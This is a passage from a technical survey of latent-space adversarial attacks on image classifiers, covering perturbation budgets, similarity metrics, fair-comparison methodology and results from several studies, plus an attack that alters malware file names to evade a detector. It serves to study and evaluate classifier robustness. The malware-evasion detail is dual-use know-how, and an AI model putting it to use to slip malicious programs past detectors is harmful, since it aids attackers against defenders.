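Khine and colleagues found it ineffective to start a targeted attack by encoding an unmodified photograph from the target class and working back towards x₀, because adding the residual of x₀ to a decoded picture of something else distorts that picture. They therefore subtract the residual from the target photograph before encoding it, so that adding it back later roughly restores the photograph.

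If the resulting picture is still not classified as the target class, they adjust its code with up to 50 steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to lower the cross-entropy loss. The attacker needs a differentiable loss for this, and a target that returns only labels does not provide one. Anyone reproducing the targeted attack needs to establish which classifier supplies the loss, because an attack that uses the target's own gradients is no longer label-only.

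### Whether the chords add dimensions

Khine and colleagues expect the chords to speed up the search as well as keep the detail in r, because of the claimed increase from k to 2k dimensions.

Their theorem states that if G is Lipschitz continuous, the set of all chords G(y) − G(x), where x and y are any two codes, has Hausdorff dimension at most 2k. Lipschitz continuity means that the distance between two decoded pictures is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their codes. Hausdorff dimension extends ordinary dimension, which is 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a smooth surface, to irregular sets. The bound holds because a pair of codes consists of 2k numbers and a Lipschitz map cannot raise the dimension.

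The theorem's limit of 2k dimensions is an upper bound, so the chords need not have more than k. If the decoder is linear, for example, the difference between any two decoded pictures is the decoded difference between their codes, so the chords have no more dimensions than the decoder's outputs.

The set of chords of a curved decoder can have more dimensions than its set of outputs. The toy decoder (z, z²) is an example. Its outputs form a curve, so k is 1. The chord from code x to code y is (y − x, y² − x²), which can be almost any pair of numbers if both codes can vary. For example, x = −0.05 and y = 0.05 give (0.1, 0). The set of all chords therefore has two dimensions, which is 2k.

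An attack on one photograph does not have this freedom, because z_s is fixed. With z_s = 1 in the toy example, the available chords are (y − 1, y² − 1), which form a curve. A change of 0.1 in the first value always comes with a change of 0.21 in the second, so the attack cannot produce (0.1, 0). The limit for one photograph is therefore still k.

An attacker could reach the other chords by searching over both codes, but this would double the number of unknowns and add changes that belong to a different part of latent space. For example, the chord (0.1, 0) describes how the toy decoder's output changes near code 0, so it gives little information about a picture whose code is 1.

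Shifting the decoder's surface by r helps the search in another way. Without the shift, the surface misses the photograph and, if r is large, may contain no picture within a small perturbation budget of it. The shifted surface passes through the photograph, because Φ(z_s) = x₀, so small latent steps give pictures arbitrarily close to it. Khine and colleagues rightly observe that the decoder's surface often fails to meet the region of misclassified pictures near the original, but moving the surface is enough to explain the improvement, without any extra dimensions.

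Their test of the residual step does not distinguish between the two explanations. They removed the step, submitted G(z) directly and compared the pictures after 10,000 queries. Without the step, the pictures were blurred, with distorted colours and missing detail, which supports the claim about r. The comparison is only visual and gives no query counts or success rates for the version without the residual, so it cannot support a claim about search speed. LGC's small perturbations in comparisons with pixel-space attacks come from the whole method, including its search procedure and its choice of autoencoder.

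### Keeping the result within a pixel budget

A tester who wants a pixel budget ε has to impose it after decoding. There are four common ways to do this.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the latent step until d fits | Any chosen norm stays within ε, under superposition | The label may change back |
| Rescale d to length ε if it is longer | The chosen norm stays within ε | The label may change back |
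| Clip every entry of d to between −ε and ε | The L∞ norm stays within ε | The largest changes lose their shape |
| Add a penalty to the loss for exceeding ε | Nothing for an individual sample | Some samples end up over budget |

Shortening the latent step keeps the perturbation a difference between two decoded pictures. Under superposition, a short enough step always keeps the sample within the budget ε, because d shrinks to zero with v. Under full decoding, the change to the sample approaches −r instead of zero, so if r is larger than ε, shortening the step cannot bring the sample within the budget.

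Rescaling and clipping act on the pixels. Suppose three entries of d are 12, 4 and −2 levels and the L∞ budget is 8. Clipping gives 8, 4 and −2, while rescaling gives 8, 2.7 and −1.3. Clipping, the projection PGD uses for this norm, changes only the entries that exceed the budget. Rescaling preserves the pattern but weakens all of it because of one large entry. It is the projection for an L2 budget. After either operation, d is generally no longer a difference that the decoder could produce from z, so enforcing a strict pixel budget this way loses some of the decoder's restriction on the shape of the change.

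Someone using full decoding can also project the total change, d − r, to fit the budget. If r typically measures 16 levels and the budget is 8, the projected change is mostly clipped reconstruction error, which leaves little of the budget for the attack. Superposition uses the whole budget for d.

Projecting at every step is better than projecting once at the end, because each step then computes the loss on an image that meets the budget, and the attack can compensate for what the projection removes. Projecting only at the end can turn a successful sample back into a correctly classified one, so with either method the tester must count successes after the last projection.

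A soft penalty, such as the one Shaar and colleagues add to their loss, is easier to combine with full decoding because it needs no projection, but it discourages violations of the budget without preventing them. Suppose the penalty is λe², where e is the amount by which a pixel exceeds the budget, and the classifier's loss still rises by s for each unit of e. The attacker's total is se − λe², which is highest at e = s/(2λ). This is above zero for any finite λ, so the attacker does best outside the budget, and raising λ only makes the excess smaller. A published success rate for a soft-penalty method therefore applies to budget ε only if someone measured the finished samples and rejected those over the limit.

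### Perturbing a later layer of the decoder

Čermák and Adam avoid choosing ε at all. They look for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. With D₁ for the part of the decoder before the perturbed layer and D₂ for the part after it, a perturbation p gives the picture:

x′ = D₂( D₁(z) + p )

The search starts from a p that already causes misclassification and then reduces the distance to the original. If a step would restore the correct label, the method uses bisection to return to a point that is still misclassified. Every intermediate and final picture is therefore adversarial, although the final one may not be close to the original.

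The attack on animal photographs used the decoder of BigBiGAN, a large generative model, to make the classifier label them "broccoli". The target class was a distant one because an untargeted attack could succeed trivially by turning one breed of dog into another. Perturbing the first intermediate layer turned a bird entirely black and made its background uniform, while perturbing the second lengthened a beak or altered the texture of fur. At the third layer, the changes were almost ordinary pixel noise. Perturbing a later layer allows finer control but reduces the decoder's influence on the shape of the perturbation.

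The method still uses full decoding, and Čermák and Adam acknowledge that it works only on pictures the decoder can represent. They measure distance from the decoded original D₂(D₁(z)), so r does not count towards the size of the perturbation. This makes no difference for handwritten digits, because they generated the originals with the decoder and r is zero, but for photographs the distance from the real photograph can be considerably larger than the measured distance. An attacker could use superposition here too, by adding D₂(D₁(z) + p) − D₂(D₁(z)) to the photograph.

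In the digit experiment, perturbations made through the decoder were larger than those made in pixel space. Across 90 pictures and against an undefended classifier, untargeted attacks through the decoder had a mean L2 distance of 15.28 when the search minimised that distance. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the change in pixel space, reached 7.85. For targeted attacks, the means were 16.78 and 10.07. Čermák and Adam attribute the gap to the decoder's restriction. This explanation fits the equal-length result for pixel gradients, but differences between the two optimisers may also contribute.

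The ratios should be read with some caution because the reported distances must be either squared or on a scale other than 0 to 1. Two 28 × 28 images with pixel values from 0 to 1 can be at most 28 apart in L2 distance, but some of the paper's averages for defended classifiers exceed 33. If the distances are squared, the untargeted perturbation is about 1.4 times as long as the pixel-space one, rather than 1.9 times.

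In the same experiment, the decoder-based attack changed the last binary digit of 19% of pixel values, compared with 32% for Carlini–Wagner. This is an advantage against detectors that look for disturbances in these digits, but it may not carry over to photographs under full decoding, because replacing a photograph with its reconstruction also disturbs the digits.

### Invertible flows

With a normalizing flow, full decoding and superposition give the same result. A flow is exactly invertible, so r is zero apart from rounding errors, and D(z + v) equals x + d. However, the attacker must search over as many unknowns as in a pixel-space attack, because a flow's latent space has the same number of dimensions as the image.

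Two attacks use normalizing flows against models whose gradients the attacker cannot see. *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows* (2020) searches around the latent code of the target image. *AdvFlow* (2020) also starts from that code and looks for a normal distribution of small latent offsets from which to sample the adversarial example. It shapes the perturbation with a flow trained on clean images to make the result harder to detect.

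Being on-manifold is also a weaker condition for a flow, because every picture is the output of some code. A natural-looking result therefore depends on staying near codes that are typical of real pictures. Yüksel and colleagues checked this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of pictures using features extracted by a neural network. Lower values mean the sets are more alike. Compared with CIFAR-10 training pictures, their latent attack scored 3.65 and PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.03 scored 23.61.

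But the latent perturbations were much larger in pixel space. Their average L2 norm was 4.61, against 1.13 for that PGD attack and 1.98 for PGD with an L2 budget of 2. Their average L∞ norm was 0.44, or about 112 levels out of 255. The changes are large because the attack limits only the latent offset. Reconstruction error doesn't contribute, since the flow has none.

### Data that cannot be added

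File names can't be added or subtracted, as superposition requires, so an attacker who changes them through a latent space has to use full decoding. In *Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings*, Galovic, Bosansky and Lisy (2021) attacked a classifier that detects malicious programs from the names of the files they open or create. An encoder turns each name into a code of 128 numbers, and the classifier works on those codes, so the attacker can compute the loss gradient with respect to the codes without passing it back through the decoder.

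A perturbed code z + v may fool the classifier, but a real program produces file names, which the encoder has to encode again. Decoding z + v into a name and encoding that name does not generally return z + v, and the classifier may label the new code correctly. Galovic and colleagues therefore added a check after every step of both FGSM and PGD. They decode the names, encode them again and classify the result, and they count a success only if the label is still wrong.

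They measured the change as the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the original name. FGSM succeeded on 56% of samples with an average change of 0.12. PGD with a step size of 2 and an L∞ limit of 2 on the latent change succeeded on 77%, with an average change of 0.17. Raising the limit to 5 increased these figures to 87% and 0.30. Raising it to 10 left success at 87% but increased the average change to 0.37, so the higher limit mostly produced more edits.

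Reconstruction error matters here, as it does with pictures, because the decoder's mistakes can add edits that the attack did not make. To limit these, Galovic and colleagues tested several code lengths. Reconstruction accuracy rose from 91.1% with a 32-number code to 98.3% with 128 numbers and 99.3% with 512. Even an accurate decoder does not ensure a usable result. One of their adversarial examples changes "BgRh53b.ini" to "10nDoebF.bae", and neither the edit distance nor the classifier's label shows whether a program would still work with the new name.

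## Measuring size and success on equal terms

A latent attack that uses full decoding changes the picture before its first step, and a limit on the latent code doesn't limit the change in pixels. Comparing it with PGD therefore takes more care than comparing two pixel-space attacks, and even that comparison is easy to get wrong. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under the same conditions. They found five programming errors in the attack code, and different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results.

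To compare a latent attack fairly with a pixel-space attack, a tester should:

1. Give both attacks the same samples, all of which the classifier labels correctly before any change.
2. Measure every change from the original x, in one norm in input space, after clipping and rounding.
3. Count a sample as a failure if it exceeds the budget, even if it fools the classifier.
4. Allow both attacks the same number of passes through the classifier, and report running time as well.
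5. Keep the smallest successful change for each sample, which may not be the last one the attack tried.
6. Plot success against the size of the change.
7. Run the latent attack once without a latent step.
8. Ask people to label the altered pictures, or a random selection of them.

The two attacks should also use the same loss and the same random resizing or cropping. Otherwise, an advantage may come from those choices rather than the latent space.

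Two attacks with the same number of iterations can do different amounts of work, because one iteration can involve several passes through the classifier. Cinà and colleagues instead count every forward and backward pass through the classifier and stop the attack at a set limit. This count leaves out the decoder that a latent attack also uses. Shaar and colleagues use 150 steps, each with four randomly transformed copies of the picture. That makes 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the classifier, plus 150 of each through the decoder. Their attack takes 38.14 seconds per picture, compared with 0.53 seconds for GI-FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM.

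### Success at every size

Let d be the size of the smallest change that lets an attack fool the classifier on a given sample. The attack success rate at budget ε is the share of samples for which d is at most ε. The table gives d for two imaginary attacks on five pictures, in levels on the 0–255 scale.

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Attack B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

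At a budget of 4, attack A succeeds on 60% of the pictures and attack B on none. At a budget of 8, A still succeeds on 60%, but B succeeds on all of them. The median change is 4 for A and 6 for B, which favours A. Reporting only one of these figures can make either attack look better, depending on which figure is chosen.

Cinà and colleagues summarise the whole curve with a score they call local optimality. They first construct a best possible attack by taking, for each picture, the smallest change that any tested attack found. Here those changes are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. They then plot the classifier's accuracy against the budget and measure the area under the curve, up to the budget at which the best attack succeeds on every picture. With five correctly classified pictures, this area is the average change, with each change capped at 7. It is 4.4 for the best attack, 4.6 for A and 5.8 for B.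 The score is:

(7 − area for this attack) / (7 − area for the best attack)

The score is 0.92 for A and 0.46 for B, and an attack that matched the best one on every picture would score 1. The score depends on which attacks the tester included, and because it is capped, it does not show that A needs 20 levels on picture 5. The full curve should therefore appear alongside the score.

PGD tends to use its whole budget even when a smaller change would be enough. To plot its success rate against perturbation size, the tester can run it at several budgets and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

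### Why a latent radius is not a pixel budget

A latent radius does not limit the change in pixels, and its units are arbitrary. Suppose a developer modifies an autoencoder so that the encoder multiplies every code by 10 and the decoder divides it by 10 before decoding. The autoencoder still produces the same pictures, but a latent radius of 1 now allows only the changes that a radius of 0.1 allowed before.

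Even with fixed units, no single factor converts between a latent radius and ε, because the decoder's singular values are uneven. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) classes attacks with a latent budget as "unrestricted" because the change in pixels has no limit. It treats the latent budget as a way to keep images close to the data manifold.

A latent radius is still useful as a setting. The tester can try a range of radii, measure how much each resulting picture differs from the original in pixels, and plot those measurements on the horizontal axis.

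### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Publications on latent attacks often report visual similarity instead of a norm. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

M is the highest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared change. Halving every change raises PSNR by about 6 decibels. PSNR does not depend on where the changes are or whether they form a pattern.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two pictures and averages the results. For a window x in the original and the matching window y in the altered picture, Zheng (2023), in *Latent Magic*, gives the formula as:

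SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Here μ is a window's mean, σ² is its variance and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical pictures score 1.

The next table applies both measures to three simple changes, using the customary constants (6.5 and 58.5 on the 0–255 scale).

| Change | L∞ | PSNR | SSIM |
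|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every value by 20 levels in a window with mean 120 | 20 | 22.1 dB | 0.99 |
| Add or subtract 8 levels at random in a plain sky | 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.48 |
| Add or subtract 8 levels at random in a coarse texture (standard deviation 50) | 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.99 |

PSNR is the same for noise in the sky and noise in the texture, although noise is much easier to see against a plain background. SSIM differs between those two cases but barely changes for the brighter window, which exceeds an L∞ budget of 16.

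LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance, passes both pictures through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal features at several layers. Its developers weighted these features to fit people's judgements of similarity. Lower values mean the pictures are more alike. Its weakness is that adversarial examples can fool its network too. Zheng objects to the Fréchet Inception Distance because an attack on the Inception network changes the same features that the distance uses. LPIPS has the same problem if its network resembles the one under attack.

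PSNR and LPIPS can rank attacks differently. Shaar and colleagues compared GI-FGSM with DiffAttack, which alters pictures with a diffusion model. GI-FGSM had the better PSNR (25.86 against 23.31 decibels) but the worse LPIPS (0.323 against 0.124).

None of these measures can prove that people won't notice a change. After screening participants for colour blindness and checking that they understood the task, Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people to rate real and altered pictures. They tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, and none produced imperceptible changes by the study's criterion.

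### Checking a budget from the average PSNR

A reader can sometimes use PSNR to detect a broken L∞ budget without seeing the pictures. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the mean squared change is at most ε². With pixel values from 0 to 1, this gives:

PSNR ≥ 10 · log₁₀(1/ε²) = −20 · log₁₀(ε)

The minimum PSNR is 24.05 decibels for ε = 16/255, 30.07 for 8/255 and 36.09 for 4/255. Every picture that meets the budget has a PSNR at or above the minimum, so an average below the minimum proves that at least one picture exceeded the budget.

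Shaar and colleagues set ε = 16/255, which should keep every pixel value within 16 levels of the original, but they enforce it with a soft penalty. Their attack's average PSNR is 22.26, 21.99 or 18.75 decibels, depending on the surrogate, and even the highest of these corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 19.7 levels. Their average success rate also stays between about 89.5% and 89.9% as ε rises from 4/255 to 32/255, another sign that the penalty does little to restrict the attack.

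The check works in only one direction, because a high PSNR does not guarantee a small L∞ norm. Changing one value from 0 to 1 in a 256 × 256 colour picture leaves PSNR at 52.9 decibels, although the L∞ norm of the change is 1. The tester must also compute PSNR against the same original that the budget refers to, at the same resolution, because resizing also changes pixel values.

### The round-trip control

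For the round-trip control, the tester classifies the unattacked reconstruction D(E(x)) and measures its distance from x.

Shaar and colleagues ran this control with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder on 1,000 pictures. The control had an average "success" rate of 10.2% across the target classifiers, with a PSNR of 25.98 decibels, an SSIM of 0.8425 and an LPIPS of 0.1183. They don't say whether they first removed pictures that the targets already misclassified, so the 10.2% may include ordinary classification errors.

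A PSNR of 25.98 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 12.8 levels. This passes the 24.05-decibel check, but the reconstructions probably exceed the budget of 16/255. If the errors followed a bell curve, about one pixel value in five would change by more than 16 levels. For a 256 × 256 colour picture, a root-mean-square change of 12.8 levels has an L2 norm of about 22, while an attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255 cannot exceed 13.9. A typical reconstruction is therefore already further from the original in L2 distance than any picture a pixel-space attack could produce within that budget.

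The control matters most when an attack has a low success rate. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 photographs, and the round trip alone makes it misclassify 90 of those 900. A weak latent attack then makes it misclassify 150 of the 900, including the same 90. The tester could report three different rates:

| What the tester counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong labels after the attack | 250 / 1,000 | 25.0% |
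| New errors among pictures the classifier had right | 150 / 900 | 16.7% |
| New errors among pictures still right after the round trip | 60 / 810 | 7.4% |

The 25% figure is misleading because it includes 100 pictures that needed no attack. The 16.7% figure is the one to compare with PGD, if the pictures meet the same budget. The 7.4% figure measures what the latent step achieved. Under residual superposition, any change in the control points to a programming error.

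Zheng builds the control into a single score, which divides a measure of lost accuracy by the relative loss of SSIM. The score measures both losses from the values after the round trip for a latent attack, but measures the SSIM loss from 1 for a pixel-space attack. Suppose both attacks end at an SSIM of 0.80 with the same lost accuracy, and the round trip alone gives an SSIM of 0.8425. The relative SSIM loss is then 5% for the latent attack and 20% for the pixel-space attack, so the latent attack scores about four times as high even though the final pictures have the same SSIM.

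Zheng reports that latent attacks score about 7 to 10 times as high as PGD. Part of that gap could come from the different starting points. Zheng acknowledges that the comparison is unfair, but gives a different reason, that pixel-space attacks are not designed to preserve SSIM.

### When the gradient disappears inside the autoencoder

A latent attack can also fail because of its decoder, and this failure makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Suppose the classifier is sensitive only to a pattern that has a singular value of 0.001 in the decoder's Jacobian J. The decoded step is approximately αJJᵀg, which squares the singular value, so it is a million times smaller than the pixel step αg. Rescaling the latent gradient to length 1 helps, but a latent step of length 1 still changes the image by only about 0.001.

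In *GRILL*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in attacks on autoencoders themselves, with no classifier involved. The attacker changes the input pixels, within an L∞ budget, to change the reconstruction as much as possible. Earlier attacks maximise the change in either the reconstruction or the latent code. If the gradient passes through a layer with near-zero singular values on its way back to the input, that layer suppresses it, and such an attack settles on a weak perturbation.

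GRILL measures how much the perturbation changes the output of each intermediate layer, adds these changes together and multiplies the sum by the change in the reconstruction. With A for the sum and B for the change in the reconstruction, the gradient of the product is:

A · ∇B + B · ∇A

If a late layer suppresses ∇B, the early layers still contribute to ∇A. But B also multiplies ∇A, so B must be small rather than exactly zero. The attack starts from small random noise, which normally makes B nonzero.

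Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested five autoencoders with 2,000 samples for each configuration, applying one perturbation to all samples. They measured the L2 distance between the reconstructions with and without the perturbation. The gains in the table are relative to the strongest earlier attack, across three perturbation budgets.

| Autoencoder | Near-zero singular values | Gain in distortion from GRILL |
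|---|---|---|
| NVAE | In several layers | 38% to 57% |
| DiffAE | In the encoder's last layer | 14% to 16% |
| TC-VAE | None found | 2% to 13% |
| β-VAE | None found | −5% to 4% |
| MAE | None found | −1% to 0% |

For NVAE at a budget of 0.04, GRILL raised the distortion from 37.64 to 58.97. The earlier attack's gradients on this model clustered near zero, while GRILL's were more spread out. With an added defence that corrects the latent code, the earlier attack reached a distortion of 29.51, compared with 59.61 for GRILL. A tester who used only the earlier attack would have overrated both the autoencoder and the defence. The gain on TC-VAE suggests that GRILL also helps for reasons other than restoring lost gradients.

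This evidence applies only indirectly to latent attacks on classifiers. Decoding takes a lot of computation in NVAE and DiffAE, so Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attacked these two models only through their encoders. A latent attack on a classifier backpropagates through the decoder. The chain rule allows the same failure there, but these experiments don't show how common it is.

A tester can check for the problem by recording the lengths of the input gradient and the latent gradient at each step. Two warning signs are a latent gradient close to zero when the input gradient is sizeable, and a success rate that stays low even at very large budgets. If PGD fools the classifier on the same pictures within the same pixel budget, the latent attack's low success rate is not evidence that the classifier is robust.

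### When the true class changes

A large latent step can cause the opposite error by turning the object in the picture into something else, which would still count as a successful attack in a simple tally. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) shows one such example and points out that distance on the manifold does not guarantee that the label stays the same.

Fazlija and colleagues set conditions that exclude these cases. The original picture must have only one correct label, so that an attacker can't claim success by moving the classifier from one valid answer to another. The classifier must get that label right before the attack and wrong after it, while people must still give the picture the same label. People's average rating of how modified the attacked pictures look must also stay within a set tolerance of their average rating for the originals.

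Checking labels takes human work. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) describes an interface that shows the labeller the original first and reveals the altered picture only if the original matches its label. It takes less work to cap the size of the change and accept a small number of label errors. With synthetic data, a program can sometimes recompute the true label from the altered code, as in *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022).

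Suppose a latent attack changes the classifier's answer on 80 of 100 pictures, and labellers find that 25 of those 80 no longer show the original class. The success rate is then 55%. The labellers should also look at the other 20 pictures. If the attack has turned a 4 into a 9 and the classifier still answers 4, the classifier is wrong, but counting only changed answers would score it as robust.

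## Results when the attacker knows the model's gradients

Over a short step, following the pixel gradient raises the loss at least as much as any other perturbation of the same L2 length. With exact gradients, a latent attack should therefore need a larger pixel change than PGD to fool the same classifier. Experiments that measure both attacks in pixels support this. Two studies report latent attacks that match or beat PGD, but most of their tests did not limit how much the latent attack could change the pixels.

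### The extra distance an on-manifold attack needs

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, measured how much further PGD has to go when it can move only along the decoder's surface. They treated each picture as follows:

1. Encode the picture and decode its code to get the reconstruction.
2. Raise one number in the code by a tiny amount, decode again and record how the reconstruction changes. Repeat this for every number in the code. The recorded changes span a flat surface that approximates the decoder's surface near the reconstruction.
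3. Run PGD on the original picture, projecting each gradient onto the flat surface before taking the step.
4. Stop when the label changes, and measure the L2 distance from the original.

They also ran ordinary PGD and an off-manifold version, which keeps only the part of each gradient perpendicular to the flat surface. The setup avoids two handicaps common in latent attacks. It uses a true projection, so uneven singular values don't distort the step, and it adds the steps to the original image, so reconstruction error doesn't count towards the distance.

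The tests used CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (labelled photographs). In the table, the distances for ordinary PGD are the on-manifold distances divided by the reported ratios.

| Data | Ordinary PGD, mean L2 distance | On-manifold PGD, mean L2 distance | On-manifold relative to ordinary | Off-manifold relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 3.68 | 364% | 103% |
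| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 623% | 101% |
| ImageNet | 0.15 | 0.85 | 570% | 102% |

The on-manifold attack had to change the images 3.6 to 6.2 times as much as ordinary PGD. An attack that removed the on-manifold part of the gradient had to change them only 1% to 3% more than ordinary PGD.

In a separate test, Shamir and colleagues took perturbations found by ordinary PGD and divided each one's length by the length of its on-manifold part. If the loss is locally linear and PGD follows the gradient, this ratio also predicts how much longer an on-manifold perturbation has to be.

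| Data | Ratio for PGD's perturbations | Ratio expected for random perturbations | On-manifold part's share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7.0 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.9 | 4% |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.5 | 2% |

The ratios predict on-manifold distances of 368%, 559% and 550% of the ordinary ones, close to the measured 364%, 623% and 570%. Most of the extra distance therefore comes from restricting the attack's direction. There is no sign here that a latent attack makes up the difference over a longer step, though it could in principle if the loss kept rising along the manifold after levelling off along the pixel gradient.

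The last column shows the share of the change in the classifier's scores that remains when only the on-manifold part of the perturbation is applied. The shares are small mainly because that part is short. For a locally linear loss, the share would be 1 divided by the square of the ratio, or about 7%, 3% and 3%.

The CIFAR-10 distance is the least reliable of the three. The on-manifold attack took steps ten times as long as ordinary PGD's, or 1.2 instead of 0.12 on CIFAR-10. A single step there was already four times the ordinary distance of 0.30, so the ratio could hardly have been lower than 400%. On MNIST and ImageNet, the on-manifold steps were 0.2 and 0.1, short compared with the distances the attack covered.

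The flat surface is also a rough approximation. Shamir and colleagues computed its directions at the reconstruction but used them at the original picture. They report that the two were, on average, an L2 distance of 2.1 apart on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.76 on ImageNet, all larger than the distance ordinary PGD needed. They also report mean squared errors, but these would imply much smaller distances (about 0.55 on CIFAR-10), so the two sets of figures cannot be on the same scale. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder covered only planes and cars, and the ImageNet autoencoder covered only goldfish and white sharks.

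### Tests with a known surface

A trained autoencoder only approximates the set of real pictures, so a latent attack can fail because the autoencoder is inexact rather than because the classifier is robust. Two studies avoid this by generating their pictures with a program, which serves as an exact decoder.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* used the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter, and the attacker can backpropagate through it to the six numbers that describe the transformation. An on-manifold attack changes these numbers, which produces the same letter in a different position or shape.

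The study also attacked classifiers of handwritten characters, clothing and faces. Here it trained a separate generative model for each class, so that a decoder trained only on fives would produce only fives. This helps preserve the true label, although a poor decoder can still produce an image that isn't a convincing five.

The pixel-space attack was PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.3 on pixel values, and the latent attack had an L∞ limit of 0.3 on the latent code. The two limits are in different units, so they are not equivalent. Both attacks ran for up to 40 steps and stopped at the first wrong label. On-manifold examples were significantly harder to find, and according to the study, ordinary adversarial examples usually changed the pixels less. The study gives no averages for the pixel changes, so it supports the direction of the result from Shamir and colleagues but not its size.

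The researchers also looked for the transformed letter closest to each ordinary adversarial example. This was almost always the original letter, which means PGD had moved nearly perpendicular to the surface. But random noise would do the same. The surface has six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, so about 99.6% of a random perturbation's length is perpendicular to it.

A more informative test varied the training data from 250 to 40,000 images. With more data, the on-manifold attack's success rate fell along with the classifier's error rate on unaltered test images. PGD's success rate barely changed, and against fully connected networks it stayed near 100%. The researchers conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are essentially ordinary generalisation errors, which more training data can reduce. Someone who tested only with the on-manifold attack would see the classifier improve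 and could miss that it was still vulnerable to PGD.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* measured the gap on the task of deciding whether a curve crosses itself, where a program can check the true label after an attack. A formula turns a code of 1,200 numbers into a curve and then into a 60 × 60 pixel picture. The classifier was a ResNet-34, a common image-recognition network, trained on 66 million pictures.

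| Attack on the ResNet-34 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.75% |
| PGD in latent space, at its most effective L2 radius (0.075) | 94.8% |
| PGD in pixel space, L2 budget 0.15 | 12.86% |

The latent attack ran at nine radii from 0.01875 to 4.8, and its success did not rise steadily with the radius. At larger radii, fewer curves kept their true label. The attack also moved some curves so far that they became easier to classify.

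The study did not match the two attacks' budgets in pixels, but this is unlikely to explain the gap of 82 percentage points, because no latent radius brought accuracy below 94.8%. The latent attack could probably have done somewhat better by avoiding changes to the true label, which did not count as successes, and by using the best radius for each picture. Neither improvement seems likely to close the gap.

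The pixel perturbations were very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 0.15 over 3,600 pixels is a root-mean-square change of about 0.6 levels on the 0–255 scale. Saving the images as 8-bit files could therefore remove part of the perturbation.

The latent attack caused few errors, mostly on hard cases. The researchers estimated each curve's distance in latent space from the point where its true label would change. About 6% of ordinary test curves were within 0.01875 of that point, compared with 53% of those the classifier got wrong without an attack. The curves misclassified after the latent attack were closer to that point than typical curves, but not as close as those misclassified without an attack. PGD in pixel space fooled the classifier on almost any curve, even clear ones.

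### Studies in which latent attacks did as well or better

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* concludes that on-manifold attacks have higher success rates than off-manifold ones. It compares PGD in the latent space of generative models with PGD in pixel space. The classifiers were trained either on unaltered images (standard training) or on adversarial examples from one of the two attacks. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

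| Data | Training | No attack | PGD in pixel space | PGD in latent space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | Pixel-space PGD | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| MNIST | Latent PGD | 98.6% | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel-space PGD | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent PGD | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
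| ImageNet | Pixel-space PGD | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet | Latent PGD | 78.1% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

Against classifiers with standard training, the latent attack was stronger than pixel-space PGD on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points, and on CIFAR-100, where it reduced accuracy to 0.3% and PGD reduced it to 7.3%. It was weaker on MNIST and slightly weaker on ImageNet. Its clearest advantage was against classifiers trained on pixel-space PGD examples.

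The different limits on perturbation size can account for much of this advantage. The pixel-space attack had L∞ limits of 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The latent-space attack had no pixel limit. Its limits on the latent code were 1, 0.1 and 0.02, which the researchers chose by looking at the quality of the generated images. If a classifier was trained only on pixel changes of up to 8/255, its failure on larger ones doesn't show that on-manifold changes are more effective at the same size.

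Reconstruction error may also contribute to the loss of accuracy. The attack uses full decoding, and the results table has no column for images reconstructed without a latent step. The researchers say that their CIFAR-10 autoencoder was not good enough and that even small changes to the latent code blurred its images. Some of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from blurring.

The same study also ran a test with a matched L2 budget. It computed the directions in which the training pictures of each class vary most and least, using principal component analysis. It then restricted PGD to the 500 directions with the most variation, as an approximation of the manifold, or to the 500 with the least. These directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so a limit on the coordinates is also a limit on the pixels, and the attack adds its perturbation to the original picture. On CIFAR-10,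 a classifier with standard training had these accuracies:

- PGD in the 500 directions with the most variation: 12%
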